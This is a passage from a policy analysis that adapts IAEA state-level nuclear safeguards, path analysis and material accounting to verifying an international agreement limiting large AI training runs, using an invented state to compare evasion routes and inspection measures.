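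The IAEA (2014) gives the example of a state that has declared a research reactor and a plant that converts uranium into other chemical forms. In one four-step route, the state removes uranium from the declared plant, shapes it into targets at a hidden workshop, irradiates the targets in the declared reactor so that some of the uranium becomes plutonium, and separates the plutonium at a second hidden site. The agency sets a separate technical objective for detecting each step. Inspectors already visit the plant and the reactor, where the first and third steps happen, but not the two hidden sites.

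The agency chooses its measures only after identifying the possible routes and setting objectives for each. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) gives the example of a state with one reactor and no other nuclear facilities. The obvious route is to remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a hidden plant. To detect work on extraction, inspectors could visit research institutes, take environmental samples there, and read what the country's scientists publish. Inspecting the reactor would not detect that work. Analysts rank the routes by their importance for safeguards, and the objectives by how much each contributes to covering its route.

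The IAEA had already analysed routes in the 1980s, when it studied how a state could divert material from each type of plant. It assumed that the state might already have everything else it needed for a bomb. It turned the results into a list of inspection activities, the Safeguards Criteria, but left out their objectives. The IAEA admits that inspectors came to concentrate on completing the activities, whether or not these still served their purpose.

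Analysts also estimate how long a route would take, which is harder than listing its steps. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the proposed methods and the historical evidence and concluded that such estimates can be very uncertain and open to bias. If analysts think a route takes two years when it takes one, inspectors visit too rarely, and if they underestimate the time, inspectors make unnecessary visits.

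According to both IAEA papers, the analysis involves no judgement about whether a state intends to follow any of the routes. Two states with the same plants and skills should get the same list of routes, even if one is a close ally of most of the Board and the other has threatened its neighbours. The analysis also covers only how a state could acquire suitable material, not whether it could build the rest of the weapon. These limits make the method easier for governments to accept, since the agency can tell a state that it has a route to plutonium without accusing it of intending to use that route.

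The IAEA does much less, however, for the United States and China, which are among the five states with voluntary offer agreements. In these states, it analyses only how material could leave the facilities selected for safeguards. At an enrichment plant, it considers the uranium fed in, the enriched product, the depleted uranium left over and the material inside the machines. It does not consider hidden plants elsewhere in the country, because a voluntary offer agreement does not prohibit them. An AI inspectorate that listed every route to a violation open to the United States or China would be doing something the IAEA has never done for either country.

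### The method as a graph and a game

Researchers at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, and their colleagues have expressed the method mathematically. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, represents a state's options as a network. Each point is a form of nuclear material, and each link is a process that turns one form into another. There are four kinds of link: diverting material from a declared plant, misusing a declared plant, importing material secretly, and processing it at a hidden plant. If a state has no enrichment plant, the analyst deletes the links for misusing one. The links for hidden plants stay in every state's network, because any state might build a hidden plant.

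Experts grade each link from 0 (attractive to the state) to 3 (unattractive) on technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three grades is the link's weight. A program then finds every path through the network to weapons-usable material and adds up the weights along each one. The total is the path's length, and the shortest path is the most attractive.

In the last stage, the state and the inspectorate play a game. The state either complies or chooses a path, and the inspectorate chooses a set of technical objectives it can afford. Ignoring false alarms, compliance is worth zero to the state. Success along a path is worth d, which is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of this one, so d is 1 for the most attractive path and smaller for the others. Getting caught costs the state b. If β is the chance that the inspectorate misses the violation, the state can expect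 to gain

dβ − b(1 − β)

A violation stops paying when this is zero or less, which happens when the probability of detection reaches d / (d + b).

Each extra step on a path gives the inspectorate another chance to detect the violation. The model multiplies the probabilities of missing each step, so a four-step path needs only a 44 per cent probability of detection at each step to reach 90 per cent overall, compared with 90 per cent at the only step of a one-step path. This assumes that the checks fail independently, which is doubtful if one skilled organisation is hiding all the steps.

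The program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own, and then for the cheapest set of objectives that makes compliance the state's best choice. In a case study of a fictional state with a large civil fuel cycle, the method produced 2,060 plausible paths, of which analysts examined 21 in detail. The most attractive was the secret import of uranium already enriched enough for a weapon, with a length of 2.33 and a detection target of 90 per cent. The longest of the 21 had a length of 12 and a target of 64 per cent.

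Those targets depend on an assumption about b. The case study took 90 per cent, the IAEA's traditional "high" level, as the target for the most attractive path. This fixes b at one-ninth, which means the state is assumed to value a successful violation nine times as much as it fears being caught. If it valued success only as much as it feared being caught, 50 per cent would be enough. Setting the targets therefore requires a judgement about a government's motives, even if listing the paths may not. The Jülich model gives every state the same b to avoid discrimination, but nobody can check whether that value is right for any of them.

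The formula also gives every state's easiest path a value of 1, so a country that would need twenty years to complete its easiest path would face the same 90 per cent target for that path as a country that would need six months. This treats states equally but saves little effort in the countries where the danger is smallest.

The biggest gap is the chance of finding a hidden plant. Inspectors can calculate how likely they are to notice missing material in a store, but a hidden plant can be anywhere in the country. Listner and colleagues call this an unsolved task and offer four ways to approach it:

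- Assume that a full set of measures works as well on hidden plants as on declared ones and finds 90 per cent of violations, with half the measures finding 45 per cent. The authors concede that nobody could properly validate these figures.
- Use Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely a hidden plant is, given the signs that inspectors have found. This requires a starting probability for each state. Giving every state the same one would be fair but, in their words, "hardly reflects reality".
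- Count past cases and divide the violations missed by all violations. There are few cases, and a violation that nobody ever discovered is absent from the count.
- Divide the analysis of information into five stages, from planning to reporting, and estimate the errors in each. If each stage has a 10 per cent chance of losing the vital clue, the whole process loses it 41 per cent of the time.

The Jülich results vary a great deal with the figure chosen, so a plan that looks precise can rest on a guess. Kim and colleagues describe replacing human judgement with algorithms as contentious and want evidence before anyone settles the matter. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes the IAEA's middle course, a software tool that its evaluation groups can use to analyse paths and apply the agency's standard goals for covering them. The tool assigns a performance target to each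 technical objective and gives the minimum frequency and intensity of inspection needed to meet it. Analysts still run the analysis, but two groups looking at similar states should now arrive at similar plans.

The approach can also serve other treaties. In November 2014, participants in an exercise at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy, tested it on an invented agreement between two nuclear powers to cap their arsenals.

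### Six routes for an invented state

Suppose a state called Norland has joined the reference agreement. It has two declared data centres, each with 100,000 covered chips about as fast as Nvidia's H100, and it makes no chips of its own. Its power stations supply 20 gigawatts on average. The agreement requires states to declare training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so Norland would violate it by carrying out such a run in secret. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run just above the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours, wherever Norland did it.

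This analysis ends with a trained model, as the nuclear analysis ends with the material. The computing times below follow from the chips' speed, but the times for building, buying and making contracts are rough assumptions.

| Route | What Norland needs | Rough time | Observable signs | Measure that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run in a declared data centre | 20,000 of its own chips | 5 months | Unexplained chip-hours; heavy traffic within one group of chips | Tamper-proof usage records, compared with power readings |
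| Declared chips moved elsewhere | 10,000 chips; a building with 14 MW | 6 months to prepare, 10 to compute | Missing chips; lower power use at the declared site | Counts by serial number |
| Chips obtained outside the register | 10,000 unregistered chips; a building with 14 MW | At least a year to collect, 10 months to compute | Sales that match no register; construction; recruitment | Factory and customs records; satellite images; tips |
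| Computing rented abroad | About $140 million, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour | Weeks to arrange, 10 months to compute | Large, long orders; payments | Customer records from the host state |
| Many small linked sites | 10,000 unregistered chips; 100 sites with 140 kW each | At least a year to collect, 19 months to compute | Constant traffic between sites; similar purchases | Factory records; network data; tips |
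| Model acquired without training | A copy of the model's weights | Hours to days | A break-in at a developer; sudden new abilities | None in the agreement; the developer's own security |

The small sites take longer because their chips spend more time waiting for data from one another. The 19-month figure assumes that utilisation falls by half.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, divides the task similarly. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing was what its owner claimed, that the owner had accounted for all use of known data centres, and that nobody was hiding data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The paper covers operations that use thousands of chips for several months. All of Norland's six routes except copying a model are on that scale.

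One can use the Jülich method to grade the five routes that involve computing. The weights below are only illustrative, with 1 for a fairly easy step and 2 for a fairly hard one.

| Route | Steps and weights | Length | Detection needed if b = 1/9 | Detection needed if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run in a declared data centre | Misuse, 1 | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| Computing rented abroad | Rental and run, 1 | 1 | 90% | 50% |
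| Declared chips moved | Removal, 1; hidden run, 1.67 | 2.67 | 77% | 27% |
| Chips outside the register | Purchase, 2; hidden run, 1.67 | 3.67 | 71% | 21% |
| Small linked sites | Purchase, 2; linked run, 2.67 | 4.67 | 66% | 18% |

An expert could fairly dispute any of these weights, but small changes to them have little effect on the targets. If misuse of a declared data centre had a weight of 1.33, its target would fall from 90 to 87 per cent. The assumption about how much Norland fears being caught matters far more, as the last two columns show.

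The two most attractive routes have only one step each, so a single check on each must provide the whole 90 per cent chance of detection. A nuclear inspector who misses the removal of uranium may still find the hidden workshop or the misused reactor. But an AI inspector who misses a run in a declared data centre has no later step to detect, because Norland already owns the building, the chips and the power supply.

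Visits alone would hardly achieve this. Even if inspectors recognised every forbidden run they saw, they would need five random visits a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching one that lasts 145 days on 20,000 chips. They would need 28 if Norland used all 100,000 chips at the site and finished in 29 days. Accounting for computing time works better because the run uses the same number of chip-hours in both cases. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 8 per cent of the annual computing capacity of a site with 100,000 chips. If inspectors can account for the site's work to within 2 or 3 per cent, they will see a gap in the accounts, but if their error is 10 per cent, they could miss it.

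The equipment for such accounting is not ready. Baker and colleagues propose security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. They expect a determined state could get around all of these until engineers make substantial progress. Their other proposals depend on people: whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Governments could introduce these much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

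Moving declared chips is easier to detect. If Norland removes 10,000 of its 200,000 chips, inspectors who check 45 at random have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. The chips must stay away for the whole run, about 289 days, so one such check a year on a random date would have a roughly 71 per cent chance of revealing the removal. To reach the target of 77 per cent, the inspectorate then needs only a 20 per cent chance of finding the hidden site. This method depends on a register of chips, because without one inspectors could not tell that any were missing.

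If the chips never entered the register, inspectors have to look for the site itself. A building that draws 14 megawatts uses 0.07 per cent of Norland's electricity, far too little to stand out in national statistics. Production records are more promising, but they need to be very accurate. If the world's factories shipped five million covered chips in a year, 10,000 missing ones would be 0.2 per cent of the total, and ordinary commercial errors could easily be larger. Smuggling under export controls has already shown that paper trails for chips can fail. With 100 small sites, the inspectorate would have the same trouble with the records and less chance of noticing a building, but the longer run would give it more time and the constant traffic would give it another clue.

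The sixth route resembles the one that ranked first in the Jülich case study, where the state imported finished weapons material and skipped every other step. A secret import of uranium leaves a shortage in the supplier's accounts, but copying a model does not, because the original stays where it was. Norland also would not have violated the reference agreement, though a count of its chips would still show how heavily it could use the model.

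A nuclear analyst can rule out many routes for a country with no reactors or enrichment plants. Under the AI agreement, a country with no data centres could still buy chips secretly, rent computing abroad or copy a model. It would have only two fewer routes than Norland, so tailoring inspections to each state would save less effort than it does in nuclear safeguards.

### A campus in the Gulf and a tenant in Southeast Asia

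Comprehensive safeguards cover nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". For a reactor, all three criteria are usually met by the same state, because the building stands in one country and its operator needs that country's licence and is usually based there. For computing, different states can easily meet them, because the owner of the chips, the company giving them instructions and the building that houses them can each be in a different country.

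Suppose an American company operates a campus with 100,000 covered chips in a Gulf state. The campus is on the Gulf state's territory, so it belongs in the assessment of that state. Jurisdiction is less clear, because the Gulf state licenses the campus, but the United States can also make rules for its own companies abroad and attach conditions to the chips it allows them to export. Control is even harder to assign, because the nuclear wording refers to control by a state, and a private company's control over its machines does not automatically count as its government's. The United States could say that it was not responsible for the campus. A rival could reply that a government able to order the company to stop a training run has enough control to be responsible.

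If the inspectorate lists the campus only under the Gulf state, its assessment of the United States omits a site that can carry out a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days. If it lists the campus under both states, the chips appear twice, which does little harm under the reference agreement as long as the inspectorate marks the duplicate. Under a chip cap, the two governments would have to agree on whose allowance the 100,000 chips count against, and each would want them counted against the other's.

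If the Gulf state has not joined the agreement, the control clause can oblige the United States to declare the campus, but it can't give inspectors the right to enter the Gulf state. They would have to rely on American records and whatever the company could show them remotely. To address this, an agreement could forbid its members' companies to operate large data centres in states that refuse inspection.

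A Chinese firm could rent 10,000 chips from a local company in Southeast Asia, send its code and data over the network, and download the finished model. The chips would be outside China, and neither the firm nor the Chinese government would own them, so inspectors could count every chip in China and find China's declaration correct. The host state could also declare its data centre correctly while knowing little about the firm's work beyond the firm's name and bill.

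The training run takes place in the host country, but a firm in China controls it. China has jurisdiction over that firm, even if the government did not direct the run. If an agreement makes only the host responsible, a small country has to supervise one of China's largest companies. If only China is responsible, inspectors have to check a run on machines in another country. The problem becomes worse if the firm splits a run of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP equally between two countries. Each host then sees only 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is below the threshold, although the full run exceeds it.

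The most workable rule divides the duties. The host declares the chips, the site and its large customers. The customer's home state declares the run, including any parts done abroad. The inspectorate then compares the two declarations. Nuclear safeguards already divide reporting in a similar way. When a state exports uranium concentrate for nuclear use to a state without nuclear weapons, it reports the shipment, and the importer reports its arrival. The IAEA also uses what it learns in the five nuclear powers under their additional protocols to improve its conclusions about other states. American records of chip exports and Chinese records of foreign rentals could also improve an inspectorate's conclusions about other states.

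The comparison fails if the host stays outside the agreement or if the tenant hides behind a company registered in a third country. Someone in the inspectorate also has to be responsible for making the comparison. The IAEA sets up one evaluation group for each state, an arrangement that would split information about the Chinese firm's run between at least two files. An AI inspectorate would need a group that follows large customers across borders, in addition to the groups for individual states.

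### Assessing companies or the supply chain instead

An assessment should cover a whole state rather than individual companies, because only a state can sign a treaty, admit inspectors and answer to other governments for what they find. Assessing only companies could also miss violations, since a company can set up a subsidiary and a military laboratory may not be a company at all. The worst violation would probably be a government's own secret project, which might not appear in any company's records. Company files would still have some advantages. Few organisations can afford a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and each of them knows what it has trained, where and on whose machines. A file on the Chinese firm would contain both halves of its divided run, and a file on the American company would include its Gulf campus.

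Inspectors could instead start with the supply chain and follow chips from the factories to their owners in any country. This offers the best chance of finding chips that no state has declared, and it avoids the argument over the Gulf campus because a chip has only one location at a time. However, it doesn't show what the owner computes, and it starts too late to track chips sold before the agreement. A state with its own chip factories would also have to admit inspectors to them.

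| Route | Site inspections | State | Company | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run in a declared data centre | Good, with usage records | Adds little | Good, if records are honest | None |
| Declared chips moved | Reveal the loss | Helps to find the destination | Partial | Good only if tracking continues after sale |
| Chips outside the register | None | Partial | Weak | Best |
| Computing rented abroad | Only at the host's site | Good only with the host's records | Best | None |
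| Small linked sites | None | Partial | Weak | Good for newly made chips |
| Model acquired without training | None | Weak | Partial, at the victim | None |

So the state view adds most to site inspections when chips have left the declared system or never entered it. An analyst can then connect a gap in the customs records with a new power line and a laboratory's sudden recruitment of engineers, even though no single site contains all three clues. The state view adds least on the route that Norland would find easiest, an undeclared run in a data centre that inspectors already visit, because the evidence is inside the building.

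A state-level assessment can also miss a training run on computing power rented abroad, unless it tracks what the state's companies rent in other countries. It still makes sense to hold the state legally responsible, but the investigation should not be confined to its territory. The IAEA can more easily match its investigations to the state that is legally responsible, because foreign customers rarely operate nuclear plants remotely. An AI inspectorate would have to base its conclusion about Norland partly on files about Norland's companies, their computing providers and the factories that supplied them both.

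## Declarations of chips, data centres and training runs

Inspectors can find a contradiction only if Norland has declared something that other evidence can contradict, so what a state must declare limits what they can notice. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state mainly declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. The Additional Protocol extends these declarations to activities and equipment that involve no nuclear material.

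### What the Additional Protocol added

A hidden enrichment plant does not appear in uranium accounts, but somebody has to design it, make its centrifuges and construct a building. Under the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), a state therefore describes the nuclear fuel cycle research that its government funds, authorises or controls anywhere in the world, even if the work uses no nuclear material. The state also maps each nuclear site and describes every building on it. It reports the scale of work at factories that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts, and the quantity, date and place of intended use for each export of listed equipment. It also provides its approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

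Most of these entries are general descriptions, and for uranium mines the protocol expressly requires no detailed accounting. The entries are useful because inspectors can compare them with one another. If a factory makes enough parts for 5,000 centrifuges and the country's only enrichment plant has 3,000, the government should be able to explain where the remaining parts went.

The deadlines suit the nuclear industry, whose facilities take years to build. A state has 180 days to submit its first declaration and then updates most of it by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year, so it need not declare a building finished in January 2027 until May 2028. It must report exports within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so it has until 30 May to report equipment shipped on 1 January. In those five months, 20,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An AI agreement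 would have to require notice before large shipments of chips, as the IAEA does for all but small transfers of nuclear material.

The recognised nuclear powers declare less than states without nuclear weapons. The UK government agreed to describe its fuel-cycle research only if it does the work for or with a state without nuclear weapons, or if the work is otherwise relevant to one. It reports on equipment factories only if they are linked to such a state's fuel cycle. If the United States and China copied this arrangement, they would declare the computing they supply to other countries but not their own largest data centres.

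### An AI declaration, item by item

| Nuclear declaration | AI counterpart | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment manufacture | Covered chips made, by factory and model | Purchases of silicon wafers and memory |
| Exports of listed equipment | Every sale or transfer, with serial numbers, buyer and place of use | The buyer's own report |
| Buildings on each site | Data centres, with power supply, cooling, halls and the network links between them | Electricity bills, visits, satellite images |
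| Operators of related locations | Owners, and tenants who rent more than a set number of chips | The tenant's declaration in its home state |
| Operating information agreed with the IAEA | Training runs above the threshold, with dates, chips, operations and number format | Usage records and power readings |
| Research without nuclear material | Research on training methods, especially across distant sites | Publications and recruitment |
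| Ten-year plans | Planned data centres, grid connections and chip orders | Building permits and utilities' forecasts |

Chip production is hard to declare accurately because chips become countable only late in the process. Factories print many chips on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and some of them do not work. If each wafer holds 60 large chips, a factory that reported 70 per cent of them working when the true figure was 80 per cent could leave 60,000 good chips undeclared from 10,000 wafers. Inspectors would need the factory's test records as well as its sales figures, and they should start counting no later than packaging, when the chip is joined to its memory.

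The layout of a data centre matters as well as its size. Two halls with 50,000 chips each can work on one training run if a fast enough link connects them, and a new cable between them is much less visible than a new building. A declaration that listed only floor area and megawatts would not show the new cable.

Research is the hardest item to handle. The protocol requires a government to report research that it funds or controls, but only to make "every reasonable effort" to provide information about certain private research. Private companies do most of the research on frontier AI, so the weaker duty would cover most of what inspectors wanted to know. A stronger duty would extend to thousands of university projects and to the trade secrets that companies guard most closely. It may be enough to ask for general descriptions of research on a few subjects, such as training over ordinary internet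 connections, since progress there would allow hidden sites to be smaller and more scattered.

A company should declare a training run before it starts, or inspectors may learn about it only when the model is finished. Because plans change, the company would update the number of chips and operations during the run. The IAEA already uses this kind of reporting at some fuel plants, where operators send details of their work, often daily, to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors then arrive at short notice and compare the entries with what they find. Operators submit their records before they learn of a visit, so they cannot adjust them to suit the inspection. A data centre could report its list of jobs in the same way.

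### What governments already collect

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) gives some idea of which reports could come first. Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for a counterpart to each in both model development and compute. Krawec judged each counterpart on four kinds of feasibility: its technical complexity, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would be willing and able to introduce it, and whether they could do so within about a year.

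Of the three tools Krawec discusses at length, a public database of open-source information rates high because researchers could build one without permission. Voluntary reporting rates medium. In the IAEA's version, states submit extra trade data or report more often than required. AI companies already publish "system cards" on their models' abilities and risks, and Krawec thinks they might also announce when they take part in outside audits and publish summaries of their compute use, partly to head off stricter laws. A full hardware inventory for each data centre, covering processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling, rates low because it needs a central body with the power to demand it.

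These ratings reflect how soon somebody could start using each tool, not how much it would reveal. A company can leave anything inconvenient out of a voluntary report. The inventory has the lowest rating of the three, but it is the only one that inspectors could check chip by chip. The main reason for its low rating would disappear under the reference agreement, where the central body is assumed to exist.

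Governments have begun to require some relevant reports for other purposes. The European Union has the most extensive requirements on training. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also document the compute, time and energy used in training, and the Commission can request this documentation. Separate EU energy rules require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, equivalent to roughly 400 H100s, to report their floor area and their electricity and water use every year. That threshold is lower than most AI agreements would need, but the reports do not list chips or tenants, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

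In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and computing clusters with a peak above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. These requirements were close to the declarations in the reference agreement, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to provide an inventory of their chips. A Texas law of 2025 requires customers who want a new grid connection of 75 megawatts or more, enough for over 50,000 H100s, to tell the utility about their backup generators and any similar requests they are making elsewhere in the state.

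American export controls generate records of individual shipments, since a company that applies for a licence names the buyer and the intended use. These records contain little information about chips that stay in the United States or about what happens after delivery. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how buyers use exported chips, they might be able to drop some blanket bans. That would give chip makers a commercial reason to support verification. In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public register with the internet regulator, and large data-centre projects go through an energy review, but neither procedure was designed to count chips.

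If an inspectorate managed to obtain all these reports, it would know a fair amount about models sold in Europe and about where new data centre campuses might be built. It would still not know how many chips each country already has, which is the figure any set of accounts must start from.

### Balancing the chip account

Nuclear accountants compare what a plant's books say it should hold with what they find there:

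unaccounted = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a state starts the year with 1,000,000 covered chips, receives 200,000 and removes 50,000. It should have 1,150,000 left. If a count finds 1,148,000, the balance is

1,000,000 + 200,000 − 50,000 − 1,148,000 = 2,000

Two thousand H100s would need about four years for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but only two weeks for one of 10<sup>24</sup>, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Whether the gap is urgent depends on the agreement's compute threshold. If 2,000 chips went missing every year for five years, the total would reach 10,000, so inspectors also need to keep a running total, as the IAEA does for nuclear material.

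For nuclear material in countable items, such as fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects a balance of exactly zero and investigates anything else. For powders and liquids it expects a difference, because every measurement has an error. Under standards from the 1970s, the expected uncertainty for a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1 per cent, which is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year. With a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent, the annual balance alone would give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it came to about 234 kilograms, so they also need cameras, seals and more frequent balances.

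Chips have the advantage of being countable. In the example above, a 1 per cent error would be 11,500 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a little over eight months. If each chip has a serial number, there is no physical reason for such an error.

The errors come instead from what happens to chips in ordinary use. In 2024 Meta reported that faulty chips interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100s 148 times in 54 days. If Meta had scrapped a chip after each fault, it would have lost about 6 per cent of its stock in a year at that rate. Many of these chips probably worked again after a restart, and nobody outside the industry has good figures for permanent failures. A state with a million chips could exploit this uncertainty by reporting 40,000 failures when only 30,000 chips had failed. It would then have 10,000 undeclared working chips, and the balance would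 still come to zero.

Nuclear safeguards have separate rules for different kinds of loss. An operator can write off material as a "measured discard" only after measuring or estimating it and disposing of it in a form unsuitable for further nuclear use. Material that the operator cannot recover but still stores becomes "retained waste", which no longer counts in the site's inventory but stays under safeguards. Under an AI agreement, owners could keep failed chips until inspectors had checked the serial numbers and watched the chips being crushed.

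Resale and warranty replacements can also confuse the records. A broker may buy old servers, split them up and sell the parts in three countries, or a manufacturer may take back a faulty board and send a replacement with a new serial number. Nuclear accountants record the difference between what the sender reports shipping and what the receiver reports receiving, and a chip register could do the same for each sale. But chips sold before the agreement may have passed through several owners who kept no record of serial numbers, so the first few balances would probably contain many honest errors.

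A single total can also hide errors that cancel out. A gap of 2,000 could mean that 12,000 registered chips are missing and 10,000 unregistered ones have been added. Matching serial numbers would expose this. It would also prevent a state from moving the same chips between two sites to fill a gap at each. Nuclear inspectors call this borrowing, and counter it by inspecting both plants at about the same time.

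Even an exact balance of chips can test only whether a state's declaration is correct, not whether it is complete. If the state omits 50,000 chips from both the opening and the closing stock, the result does not change.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors can look for missing chips by checking a random sample of serial numbers. If 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips declared at a data centre are missing, each random check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is there. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

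The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. At a site with a million chips, 300 checks would be enough to find a gap of 1 per cent, but that gap would be 10,000 chips. To have the same chance of finding 1,000 missing chips, inspectors would have to check about 3,000. The IAEA therefore bases its samples on the number of items that would add up to a significant quantity, not on a fixed percentage. Its formula is an approximation, but according to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, it gives a sample at most three items larger than the exact one in any case relevant to safeguards.

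An inspector who finds a chip in the right slot must still check that it is the declared one. Nuclear inspectors often check many items with a quick method and a few with a precise one. Inspectors at a data centre might similarly scan the labels on 300 chips, then verify the identity of 30 of them using a secret key stored inside each chip. If the owner had replaced 10 per cent of the chips with cheaper ones under copied labels, the second test would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the owner had replaced only 1 per cent, the chance would be 26 per cent.

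MIRI notes that physical counts of this kind could begin almost immediately with current technology. It also describes a remote method in which several servers send signals to a chip and time the replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The method could show that a chip registered in Europe had not gone to Asia, but not that it was in its declared building rather than a hidden one in the next town. According to MIRI, a well-resourced attacker could also extract the secret key from a present-day chip and answer from somewhere else.

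### Records of what the chips did

Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what the chips have computed. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, inspectors would have to check declared computing, look for undeclared use, and confirm that declared models have the properties the rules require, such as passing a safety test.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, based on existing literature and 18 interviews with experts. They think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

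| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | The clearest view of what chips do | Untrusted suppliers; existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Vetted devices check data passing between chips against declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
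| Analog sensors | Power meters estimate total work; secure computers check declared samples | Can be added to existing chips | Needs trusted computers and defences against faked data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to introduce | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
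| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepts and hacking | A state can do it alone | Hard for other states to check |

Only the last three layers are close to ready. Some chips already have basic versions of the first layer's security features, but Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems for all three technical layers. They call for pilot projects and for outside experts to try to break these layers.

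They describe the six layers as largely independent, and the combined chance of detection depends on that. If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5 per cent chance if their failures were independent. But a small team loyal enough to keep quiet will probably also lie well in interviews. Likewise, taps and sensors could both fail if the computers that analyse their data were compromised.

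The technical layers would mainly produce usage records. In one version, the chips save a snapshot of a model's weights at regular intervals during training, and a secure component stores a short digital fingerprint of each. A snapshot altered later would have a different fingerprint. The company declares the code and data it used in each segment of training between snapshots. Inspectors then choose some segments at random. For each one, they load the starting snapshot on a computer that both sides trust, repeat the calculation and check whether it produces the next snapshot.

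The sampling formula applies here too. If a company divides a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP into 10,000 equal segments and falsifies 1 per cent of them, repeating 300 randomly chosen segments has a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one false one. This requires 3 per cent of the original computation and would take 1,000 trusted H100s 87 days. If the run is divided into 100,000 segments, repeating 300 takes less than nine days, but the company has to store ten times as many snapshots. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the snapshots would fill 200 petabytes.

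The method has weaknesses that more computing power does not fix. Chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so an honest rerun can differ slightly from the original. Inspectors have to tolerate such differences, and a cheat might hide something in them. A company could design data that pass the test but are not the data it used. It could also declare the same calculation twice, copy the first result and use the time saved for something forbidden. Baker and colleagues discuss both tricks.

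Power readings can help detect undeclared chips. Suppose a site's records account for the work of chips drawing 90 megawatts, but the meter shows 120. The extra 30 megawatts could be powering more than 20,000 undeclared H100s, or the cooling might be inefficient that week. Power use varies with the type of calculation, and engineers cannot yet predict it well enough to tell which explanation is right.

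Usage records also cover only the chips that keep them. If a chip has no recorder, or its owner has disconnected the recorder, even perfect data on every other chip may reveal nothing about that one.

### Places that are not on the list

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns about relying on declarations alone. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and states are supposed to settle suspicions by consultation. Despite the convention, the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

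One way nuclear inspectors can go beyond declared facilities is through complementary access under the Additional Protocol. They use it selectively because the protocol forbids them to check the declarations states make under it "mechanistically or systematically". They can visit any place on a declared nuclear site to check for anything undeclared, and they can visit other declared locations, such as a centrifuge factory, to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They can also ask for access to a location that the state has never mentioned.

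Inspectors have limited rights at this last kind of location. The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice and its reasons in writing, and it normally lets the state explain the matter first. Inspectors begin by taking environmental samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not resolve the question. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means. At declared nuclear sites, by contrast, inspectors already there for another purpose can ask to see any building with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

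The agency uses complementary access sparingly, about once for every 16 inspections in one reporting period. In that period, as pandemic restrictions eased, it carried out 2,262 inspections and 140 complementary accesses, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a website of Hiroshima Prefecture.

The other way is a special inspection, which a comprehensive agreement allows even without the protocol. The agency can seek one if it finds the state's information, including its explanations, inadequate. It must consult the state and needs the state's agreement to enter additional locations, although the Board can call for urgent action. In 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A request now amounts to a public accusation, so it is hard to use for ordinary doubts.

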